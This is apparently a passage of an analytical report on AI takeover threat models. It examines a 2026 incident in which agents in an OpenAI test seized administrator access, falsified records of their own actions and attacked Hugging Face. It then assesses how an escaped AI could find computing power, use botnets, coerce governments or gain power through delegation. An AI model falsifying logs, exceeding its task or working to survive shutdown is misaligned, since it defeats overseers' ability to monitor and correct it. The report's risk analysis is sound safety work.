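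The July incident provides some evidence for the early steps. Agents gained administrator access inside the company but did not keep it, and some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. In both accounts, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little or no sign of trying to deceive people, which an AI following Cotra's route would have to do for months.

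Step 3 has a small precedent. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents may simply have found the material useful, so this doesn't show loyalty between generations of models. But removing one group of agents may not be enough if their successors can continue their work.

The incident has no bearing on whether companies and governments will hand over as much as steps 4 and 5 require, which is the question about institutions that Cotra and Steckler disagree on. The five steps are also not independent. Agents that corrupted a company's monitoring would find every later step easier, while a company that reliably caught rogue deployments early would prevent the remaining steps.

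In July, people could still stop the agents. OpenAI shut down nearly all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, restricted access to its weights, and ended its training two days later. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because much more capable agents with the same motives would search for whatever holes remained. Cotra wants industry-wide standards so that companies stop producing models motivated to cheat.

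### Was it only bad security?

Several experts think the incident reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the isolation was extremely lax and that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called it negligence. *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026) likewise argues that the AI attacked Hugging Face to achieve the objective it had been given.

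Much of this is right. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, then gave it tasks that were sometimes impossible and left it running without the usual monitors. The agents were pursuing a test score, and there is no evidence that they wanted power, so it would be a mistake to read the incident as a failed takeover.

But bad security is not a reassuring explanation for anyone relying on premise (2), because the hardened-target argument assumes that assets like OpenAI's research cluster are guarded, and OpenAI is one of the richest and most closely watched AI companies. The agents also found several flaws that the software's makers had not known about, so careless settings were not the only problem. Other companies have had trouble too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have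 both said their models hacked real systems during testing.

It is also doubtful that the agents were only following instructions, which were to solve the tasks in ExploitGym. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of those tasks, but more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack soon joined in. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Training may well explain this behaviour, as Misra suggests, but OpenAI did not intend it. Behaviour that a company trains into a model by accident is still misaligned, and it could be dangerous if the model controlled something more important than a test.

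In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport questions how much anyone can learn from that written reasoning. Models sometimes produce explanations unrelated to how they reached an answer, and they may imitate science fiction about rogue AI because their training data contains so much of it. That is a good reason for caution about the agents' motives, but it doesn't explain the 41 servers. Newport first described the swarm as an ordinary way of dividing up one agent's work, then issued a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent agents. Newport advises companies to stop running such systems unsupervised and regulators to hold those companies liable for the damage.

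The independent investigation was also limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the later capture of the research cluster. They had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but Cotra told Axios that they have no way to confirm this. A company that suspected a rogue deployment might face the same problem on a larger scale if it had to use its own models to check whether they were still under its control.

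The attack on Hugging Face had already slowed by the morning of 12 July, a week before OpenAI's security team intervened. Many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had reached dozens of servers belonging to another company, but they still depended on OpenAI's test to keep them running.

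## Could an AI run on ordinary computers instead of data centres?

To survive a shutdown by its developer, an AI would need other computers to run on, and experts disagree about whether it could find them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from dangerous technologies, told Ortutay that an AI could arrange to run on outside hardware, where its developer could not switch it off. In the same article, John Thickstun called it "completely unrealistic" for copies to appear around the world, because so few places could host today's best models. If Thickstun is right, the largest AI clusters are a decisive asset for any AI that leaves its developer.

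Both could be right, because the hardware needed depends on the task. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training a new model or running a million copies.

### Memory for one copy

The numbers in a model's weights are called parameters. A computer has to keep them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed, so memory largely determines which machines can run it. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes (GB). Developers usually train with more bits per parameter and reduce them afterwards, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

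A good consumer graphics card might have 24 GB of memory, so holding the model's 500 GB would take at least 21 cards, plus a few more for the working memory it needs to process text. A data-centre chip might have 141 GB, and a common type of server holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 GB. The model fits in one of these servers with more than half the memory to spare.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | 24 GB consumer cards | Eight-chip servers |
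|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 21 | 1 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 59 | 2 |
| 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 209 | 5 |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. It was then by far the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In Moonshot's own tests, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. So a model close to the best of mid-2026 can run on two servers, but hardly anyone could run it at home.

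Serving millions of customers takes massive data centres, but running a single copy of a model needs far less hardware. Companies keep the sizes of their best closed models secret, but even a model with ten trillion parameters would fit in five servers. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That would fill nearly two million eight-chip servers. An AI that only needed to keep one copy running would therefore have a great many places to run it, though a few companies own most of them.

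### Splitting a model across home computers

An AI without a server might try to split a large model across many home computers. This is possible, but the connections between them make the model run very slowly.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it normally has to finish one before starting the next. If 21 computers each hold a part of the model, every token has to pass through all 21 in turn. Within a data centre, each handover takes microseconds. Over the internet, a message and its reply take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. If each handover takes 50 milliseconds, the handovers alone take 21 × 0.05 seconds, or about one second, for each token.

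In a data centre, each copy of an AI might generate 50 tokens a second. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, took 15.4 hours. If most of that time was spent generating tokens, a copy running at a fiftieth of the speed would need about a month to do the same.

The chain of computers could still get a fair amount done, because the first computer can start on one task's token while the second handles another's. Passing a token to the next computer means sending perhaps 32 kilobytes. Epoch AI estimates that a typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, which is enough to pass on more than 200 tokens a second across all tasks. With enough working memory, the chain could run 200 slow copies at once. They would be poorly suited to a race against a defender but might be acceptable for ordinary paid work.

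It would also be fragile. If each computer is switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time, all 21 are available together only 34 per cent of the time (0.95²¹). Spare machines would help, but the AI would have to find those too.

The simpler option is a model small enough for each machine to run alone. Copies on separate machines then need the internet only to exchange messages and files, and losing one machine removes only one copy. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are becoming more capable and easier to run on cheap hardware.

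Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a model running on a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, could match the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still its latest estimate for consumer hardware. If that gap has not changed, a model on a gaming card in December 2026 can match the best models available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. No model finished AISI's simulation of a small, undefended company network before April 2026, which falls within that range, so a model on a gaming card may or may not be able to finish it now.

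I would expect it to do worse than the estimate suggests.

Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers often tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Open models also seem to lag more in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts open models of any size 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking as of October 2026, compared with 4 months behind overall in May.

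Most hacked devices could not run even a small model. A security camera, for example, does not have 15 GB of fast memory to spare. An AI running elsewhere could still control a botnet of a million cameras, but it could not run copies of itself on them.

### From one copy to a million

Another advantage of large servers over scattered cards is that many copies can share one set of parameters, so each extra copy needs only its own working memory. The eight-chip server has 628 GB left after loading the trillion-parameter model. If each copy needs 10 GB (an invented figure), the server can run about 60 of them. A million copies would take about 17,000 servers, or 133,000 chips.

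That is less than 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, and less than half of one very large site. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. On these assumptions, it could run more than two million copies. An AI that controlled one such site would therefore have more labour than almost any scattered population of copies could provide.

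These figures also help to test Rob Lee's claim that attackers are constrained by their need for models and computing power. Lee told Sabin that a company can monitor and cut off an attacker who uses its commercial model. An open model removes that control, but the attacker still has to pay for computing. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a million copies would cost about $2.3 billion a year, or only about $2,300 each. A copy that could do a professional's work might earn that in a few weeks.

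So the need to rent chips only weakly constrains a small population of capable copies. The constraint gets stronger as the population grows, because the copies have to find more customers or victims, and because someone spending billions on chips is hard to overlook. It is also stronger for less capable copies, which might not earn enough to pay for the chips they run on.

Concentrated ownership of the chips is another constraint. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. If these five companies worked together, they could deny rogue copies most of the world's supply.

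The remaining 29 per cent is still equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s, and a million copies would need only about 3 per cent of that. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of who owns this remainder. Large owners also rent out chips, so an AI might use their hardware as a customer. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though it thinks their share may grow a lot within a few years. A few companies do control most of the suitable hardware, but Thickstun's stronger claim that there is very little of it is therefore hard to defend.

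*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, examines whether AI agents could support themselves in this way. The paper considers a future AI that could run hacking campaigns as sophisticated as those of top criminal groups, for weeks or months, without human direction. It concludes that such an AI would have several workable ways to get computing power, but that the most secure, running chips in buildings of its own, would be among the hardest. Those chips would be difficult for anyone else to switch off, but even one small cluster might cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and people would have to install and maintain it.

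Ee and colleagues are less confident about botnets. They expect trouble from mismatched hardware and slow, unreliable output, and researchers have done only limited theoretical work on running AI this way. A large model also cannot spread from machine to machine as quickly as the WannaCry program did in 2017, because it is much bigger. WannaCry was a file of about 3.6 megabytes, while the parameters of a large open model take up roughly 100,000 times as much. Uploading the 500 GB model once at 60 megabits a second would take more than 18 hours.

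Ee and colleagues think 2028 to 2030 is a reasonable guess for when AIs like this will become feasible. They assume that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every seven or eight months. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, so these AIs may become feasible sooner. Ee and colleagues also think early versions would be unlikely to escape human control and support themselves, because an escaped AI would have to find resources and pursue its own aims while people tried to shut it down.

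### Training a successor

A population of copies that can't improve will fall behind as companies train better models. To keep up on its own, it would have to train new models, which is the task that slow connections hinder most.

In the simplest form of shared training, every machine holds the whole model and trains it on a different part of the data. After each step, the machines must exchange and combine their corrections for every parameter, and none can continue until they all have the result. This happens hundreds of thousands of times.

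Epoch AI works through the example of training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At each training step, a machine has to send a 32-bit correction for every parameter, about 21 trillion bits in total, and receive as many. This takes about 8 days at 60 megabits a second, so the roughly 235,000 steps of training would take about 5,000 years. Copies of a model doing separate jobs exchange far less data, so scattered machines are much better suited to running a model than to training one.

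Researchers have found ways for machines to send much less data. Each machine can take many training steps alone before combining results with the others, and the DiLoCo method allowed up to 500 such steps with only a small loss of quality. Machines can also send only the largest corrections, or round them off. These savings make training less efficient. Going from one group of machines to eight under DiLoCo was like losing a third of the computing power, and a naive extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to get the same result.

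Several teams have used these methods to train models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such run as of March 2026. Its participants compressed their corrections more than 146-fold and combined them every 30 steps. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then communicated for 70 seconds over connections no faster than a good home broadband line. The model did about as well on standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023.

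But the participants did not use ordinary computers. Each was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, and no more than 20 contributed at once. The experiment is good evidence that distant clusters can train a model together, but much weaker evidence that hacked home computers could.

Avraham and colleagues came closer to that case in July 2026 with Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each contributor held only one part of the model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet training continued at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. Unreliable machines evidently don't prevent training, at least for a model of this size.

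The table compares these runs and the earlier INTELLECT-1 with a single large data centre, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that Fairwater can do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful training operations a second, and the usual rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Time Fairwater would need |
|---|---|---|---|
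| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | About 3 minutes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | About 26 minutes |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | About 1.5 minutes |

If hacked gaming computers worked together as well as the Pluralis-8B contributors did, matching Fairwater would take roughly 10 million of them. The real number would probably be higher, since training gets less efficient as more machines join. Even the Mirai botnet was less than a tenth of that size, and few of its devices had a graphics card.

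Training over the internet is growing quickly, however. Epoch AI found that the computing power behind the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies. Those runs still used only about a thousandth of the computing power behind the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing so fast for that long. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. That would have been impressive in 2023 but would be far behind now. Epoch AI thinks that gathering enough chips will be a bigger obstacle than the connections between them.

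Whether AI can run without data centres matters to governments as well as to a rogue AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large clusters are attractive to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. If scattered machines could do the same work, regulating the clusters would no longer be enough to control who trains powerful models.

A rogue population would have ways to improve that take less computing than training a new model from scratch. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from having a model attempt problems many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Machines can make these attempts separately, so slow connections matter less. The INTELLECT-2 project used this method on more than 800 machines across the internet to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. Scattered copies might use it to practise particular skills,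 such as hacking.

A rogue AI could stay a few months behind the leading models without training anything, by downloading each new open model. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The rogue AI would have to be willing to be replaced by a model that might not share its goals, and it would depend on companies with large clusters to keep releasing open models.

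### When would an AI need a large cluster?

The model that always succeeded on Zero Energy was only a few months of progress ahead of the one that always failed. A scattered population of AIs that was a few months behind might face defenders with far more copies of an AI that was better by about that much. If the newest model escaped, it would start level with the defenders' AI but fall behind as companies trained the next one.

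People can believe that rogue copies would be hard to eliminate without believing that the copies could get 5 per cent of the world's chips. Governments and manufacturers could shut them out of most new supply, and the copies' share of computing power would then shrink as newer chips replaced older ones. The ability to copy itself also doesn't give an AI weapons, or authority over anyone who has them.

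An AI inside a leading company has none of these problems, because the company supplies the cluster. It might start taking extra chips without any plan to gain power over people. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of METR's research on rogue deployments inside AI companies, explains that training rewards models for being very aggressive about solving the problems they are given. More computing power helps with many problems.

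A rogue AI would therefore need large clusters to outpace the AIs that companies and governments use against it. It would not need them if it only had to survive and earn money until something else changed, such as the escape of a stronger AI in the Rogue Replication Timeline, and a few rented servers might be enough to begin with.

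## What could an AI do with a very large number of hacked ordinary systems?

Hacked routers and cameras are poor places to run an AI, but an AI running elsewhere could still use them. Dario Amodei made the strongest recent claim about how far this could go in the essay that started the newspaper debate. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". This might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

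The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but Amodei argues in a few sentences that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that those abilities are arriving faster because AI now helps to build its successors. He doesn't estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

Other incidents support the part of the argument about misalignment. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese explainer on botnets, says researchers have also blamed OpenAI's agents for a May attack on RubyGems, a library of free software, though RubyGems had not confirmed this by mid-September. But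 misbehaving on a dozen websites is far less than controlling every network on Earth, and the essay doesn't explain how AI would get from one to the other.

That omission bothers Greg Notch of the security firm Expel, who told Sabin that the idea is "far-fetched" and that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show their work. Numa Dhamani thinks taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. A flaw in one company's routers usually doesn't give an attacker access to another's.

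AI may be weakening Dhamani's objection, since the variety of devices on the internet protects it mainly by making an attacker do more research. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, concludes from the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview that finding flaws is now "essentially down to energy input". If so, an attacker would need more energy for each extra kind of device, but the variety wouldn't stop the attack.

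Rahul Madduluri, by contrast, thinks swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage through a few software suppliers. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that this is realistic. Parametrix, which analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that even this accident cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, put the cost of a hypothetical attack on the world's payment systems at $3.5 trillion over five years. Compared with these figures, an estimate of hundreds of billions is not outlandish.

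That estimate is of harm, though, which is a poor guide to who ends up in charge. By the figures in the satellite analysis described earlier, COVID-19 cost the United States about $10 billion a day, or $300 billion a month, and the country's government, courts and army kept working. A swarm could therefore cause all the harm Amodei fears without coming close to a takeover.

### How large have worms and botnets been?

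In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers. A mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly, until many were too slow to use. People usually say that it reached 6,000 computers, or 10 per cent of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, who was there when someone came up with the figure, recalls that both the size of the internet and the share infected were guesses.

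The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21 billion connected devices in 2025, excluding phones and computers, so 10 per cent would now be about 2 billion, far more than in any known botnet.

| Program or botnet | Size | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Perhaps 6,000 computers | Slowed or stopped machines for days |
| Mirai, 2016 | Over 600,000 devices | Cut off popular websites for hours |
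| NotPetya, 2017 | Organisations in over 60 countries | More than $10 billion in damage |
| Android TV botnet, 2025 | Over 10 million devices | Fake clicks on advertisements |
| ResHydra, 2025 | Tens of millions of devices | Fraud |
| Aisuru-Kimwolf, 2025 | 1 to 4 million devices | Record floods of traffic |

Networks of hacked devices can grow very quickly. Mirai took over more than 65,000 devices on its first day, according to 字母榜. An Android TV botnet grew from 74,000 devices in 2023 to over 10 million two years later, according to Jacobs in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*.

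A botnet's traditional weapon is the denial-of-service attack, which sends a target so much traffic that real users can't get through. In late 2025 the Aisuru botnet sent 31.4 terabits a second at one target, enough to fill more than 130,000 home internet connections (Antipov 2026, *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма*). But the attack lasted only 35 seconds, and the internet company Cloudflare blocked it. Cloudflare counted about six times as many very large attacks in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year. In the third quarter, after police and companies had taken down several botnets, Cloudflare (2026) blocked over 8,200 attacks of all sizes an hour, compared with an average of 5,376 in 2025. It also found that attackers were shifting to shorter, more frequent attacks.

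Craig Labovitz of the network equipment maker Nokia told The Wall Street Journal that "before the concern was websites; now the concern is countries", as Jacobs reports. In 2016, a hacker named Daniel Kaye had already disrupted internet access across much of Liberia by using a version of Mirai against Lonestar, a phone company there. Someone at a rival phone company had paid for the attack. Lonestar lost tens of millions of dollars and some of its customers, and Kaye went to prison in Britain.

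Even 30 million devices would be only about 0.14 per cent of the 21 billion. But criminals stop growing a botnet when more devices would bring them more attention than money, so these botnets' sizes are weak evidence of how many devices an attacker could hack.

### Devices that nobody will fix

Many cheap devices never get fixes for flaws in their software, whereas a flaw in a laptop's software becomes less useful to attackers as owners install the fix. Madhavapeddy writes that hundreds of millions of devices can't easily be upgraded and will run vulnerable software essentially forever. An attacker can therefore use publicly known flaws, and each newly discovered flaw adds to the number of devices they can hack.

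When the US government took down one botnet in August 2025, as many as 95,000 hacked machines lost their operator. Jacobs reports that criminals raced to seize them, and that the Aisuru botnet got more than a quarter. They could do this because the takedown hadn't fixed the machines' vulnerabilities.

These devices would give an AI a base that software updates could not remove, which is one reason to take the word "persistent" in Amodei's claim seriously. But they are mostly cameras, recorders, routers and television boxes, which can be used to send traffic, watch a room or hide where a message came from. Few control anything that a government could not go a week without.

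### What could an AI get in exchange?

Hacked devices are useful to an AI only if it can turn access to them into something else, most obviously money. Botnet operators rent out their devices, fake advertising clicks or extort their victims. US prosecutors say the operator of one botnet, 911 S5, made about $99 million between 2018 and 2022 by selling access to internet connections at 19 million IP addresses. That is about $5 per address in total, and about $22 million a year. Renting chips to run one copy of a large model might cost $2,300 a year, so the income from 911 S5, one of the biggest botnets ever found, would pay for fewer than 10,000 copies.

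Breaking into one valuable target can bring in far more money than hacking many ordinary systems. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The theft brought in 15 times as much as the 911 S5 botnet did in more than four years, enough to run about 650,000 copies of the AI for a year.

An AI might use a broad campaign to find the few victims worth extra effort. People can't read the files on a million computers, which is partly why the SolarWinds hackers used so little of their access. A language model could read most of them and pick out the accountant with access to a large account or the official with a secret. Sabin describes a worm that researchers at the security firm Calif built with AI's help. It could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, read private messages and spread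 to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. For an AI, information on that scale would probably be more useful than all the traffic that hacked cameras could send.

### Why disruption rarely wins anything lasting

The political scientist Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) makes the classic argument against expecting much from disruption. Hacking mostly does temporary harm, because victims repair their systems. That harm changes who holds power only if the attacker uses the disruption to take something the victim can't easily take back, which usually requires physical force. Without such force, the attacker has only angered an opponent who will soon recover.

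Gartzke's example is Pearl Harbor. Japan's 1941 raid put much of the US Pacific Fleet out of action for a time, and Japanese forces used that time to conquer territory across South-East Asia and the Pacific. The raid would have made little sense without those invasions. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" would also make little sense without an invasion to follow, so Gartzke expects hacking to be most useful to states that are already strong.

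Hackers working for Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program. It caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took about ten days. But the attack did not change the Ukrainian government's policies or give anyone control of Maersk.

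An AI might get around Gartzke's argument in two ways. First, it might need only a short time, for example to move copies of itself somewhere safe while everyone was busy with an outage. The argument allows for this, but the outcome would then depend on what the AI did with the time, and a few days would not be enough to build an army. Second, the harm might last. Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya had finished, but a swarm could attack new machines as fast as people installed them. If it could keep this up for years, Gartzke's main premise, that the harm is temporary, would fail.

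Even then, permanent disruption would leave the AI in control of very little, as in the story of the runaway cyberweapon. An AI that wrecked the internet would also lose what its scattered copies use to communicate, earn money and rent computers, while soldiers and police could still work by radio.

### Speed, intensity and control

Hackers have also found it hard to cause exactly the disruption they want. They work inside systems that someone else designed and owns, and have to learn how those systems work without being noticed. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the cyber conflict researcher Lennart Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off between speed (how soon an operation is ready), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how well the attacker can steer its effects). Moving quickly leaves less time to study the target, so the effects are weaker or less predictable. More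 harmful effects are harder to contain and more likely to expose the operation before it is finished.

The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 chose their targets precisely, but they needed up to 19 months to prepare for an outage of several hours. The NotPetya attack on Ukraine did far more harm, but it spread well beyond the country and hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft.

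Much of this trade-off comes from a shortage of skilled labour, which AI could relieve. A large team of agents might do months of network study in days. GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than a day for a typical run through AISI's hardened range, although no defenders were trying to stop it. A swarm could also study thousands of targets at once, and so be both quick and destructive. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

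"Good enough" may be sufficient for disruption, but control requires more. AI should help here too, because an agent can adapt to what it finds, which NotPetya could not. But more labour would not remove some of the uncertainty. CrowdStrike knew its own product better than any intruder could and still caused the 2024 outage by mistake. OpenAI's agents also lost some of their access after crashing one of the company's internal services.

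Secrecy also gets harder as a campaign grows. Suppose an AI hacks 10,000 organisations and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of noticing and working out what is going on. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. The AI could lower this chance by striking everywhere within hours. But it would then have less time to learn what its attack would do, so having more labour reduces Maschmeyer's trade-off without removing it.

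Unlike an AI that only wanted to cause damage, an AI attempting a takeover would need to control the effects of its attacks. It would need to keep some places connected and supplied while cutting off others, and any threats it made would need to produce the effects it had promised.

### Ruling by threat

Since disruption by itself wins so little, an AI might do better to threaten disruption instead. *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is still the standard account of how threats work. The victim has to believe that the attacker can and will carry out the threat, be able to do what the attacker wants, and expect that complying will end the threat. A victim that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

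Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, often meets all of these conditions. In 2021 criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company stopped the pipeline and paid about $4.4 million, a tiny sum compared with the company's losses. The gang had a reason to keep its word, because future victims would not pay a gang known to break its promises.

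Governments are harder to coerce. In 2022 the Conti gang attacked more than two dozen public bodies in Costa Rica, demanded $10 million, then raised that to $20 million and announced that it would overthrow the government. The attack disrupted tax collection and customs for weeks. Costa Rica declared a national emergency and refused to pay, and Conti broke up soon afterwards. This is the closest recorded case of an attempt to bring down a government with hacked office computers, and it failed even though Costa Rica has no army. An AI with a very large number of hacked systems could do much more harm than Conti did, but the result fits earlier research. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, examined hacking between rival states and found that it seldom produced concessions, and that when it did, the attacker was usually applying other kinds of pressure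 as well.

A large number of footholds would help an AI most by making its threats credible. Hackers who threaten one power company and prove that they can get in also show the company what to fix. An AI with footholds in 100,000 organisations could shut down 50 of them as a demonstration and still threaten the rest. This works only if the footholds rely on different flaws or on devices that nobody can fix. If they all depend on one fixable flaw in one product, the demonstration may lead to a fix that removes them all.

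Having more hacked systems would help the AI much less with the demand itself. A government could agree to leave a certain data centre running or to drop an investigation. Handing over power is different, because each concession would make the government less able to resist the next one. A government that expected this would have good reason to resist at the start, while it still had an army and the means to shut data centres. The AI would do better to keep its demands small and hide the connection between them, but a threat is also easier to ignore when its source is unknown and its purpose is unclear.

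The AI would also have trouble convincing its victims that giving in would end the threat. In 2024 the American company Change Healthcare paid a $22 million ransom, and then a second group that held the same stolen data tried to extort it again. A government facing a swarm of AI copies would have to wonder whether all of them would honour a bargain made by some of them. It also couldn't check that the AI had left its systems. An AI might gradually earn a reputation for keeping promises, as some ransomware gangs have, but it would be asking for much more trust than they do.

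Threats might work better against a million separate victims than against one government. Ransomware gangs negotiate with each victim individually, so the size of their staff limits how many they can handle. AI agents could study each victim, demand a sum it could afford, and ask some for favours instead of money. Each hospital or small firm might sensibly give in, although all of them would be safer if none did. The British government said in 2025 that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, partly to make them less attractive targets. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce against favours, such as an administrator leaving an account open or a manager signing a contract, because the victim would have good reason to hide them.

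## Could an AI gain power without breaking into anything hardened?

An administrator who is threatened into leaving an account open gives an AI access it would otherwise have to steal. People also willingly give AI systems a great deal of access because the systems are useful. If an AI could get computing power, armed force and factories with people's consent, it might never have to break into a defended network, even a decisive one.

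### Authority given by people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose power without any AI planning to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect it matters more that these systems can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't neglect them all for long. As AI takes over the work, these systems depend less on people, and voting and striking lose some of their force. Trouble in one system can then spread to the others, for example when companies that profit from replacing workers spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens to them, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

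States matter most for a takeover because they hold most of the world's hard power. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which needs its citizens less and tends to listen to them less. Soldiers and police also restrain governments today, because they can refuse orders and may stand aside or rebel if a government mistreats the population they come from. An automated army would do none of these things unless someone designed it to.

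An AI in this position would not need to hack anything, because tax offices, courts and armies would already be running on it. It would need people to keep delegating for years without taking the work back. Even then, the result might not be an AI takeover, because the process requires no coordinated power-seeking and could leave power scattered among many AI systems with none in charge. But if one of those systems did seek control, it would face much less resistance than it would today.

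*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller and nearer danger, which it calls institutional compromise. An institution gives an AI access to powerful systems for economic or political reasons, and the AI exploits or mishandles that access. In the paper's example, a defence ministry rushes to put a barely tested AI in charge of military supplies. The AI pursues efficiency so hard that it starts rerouting supplies based on its own assessment of threats. When officials question a decision, it gives an explanation that satisfies them. After six months, the ministry can hardly overrule the AI without disrupting operations. Then fighting breaks out, and troops at the front run short of supplies.

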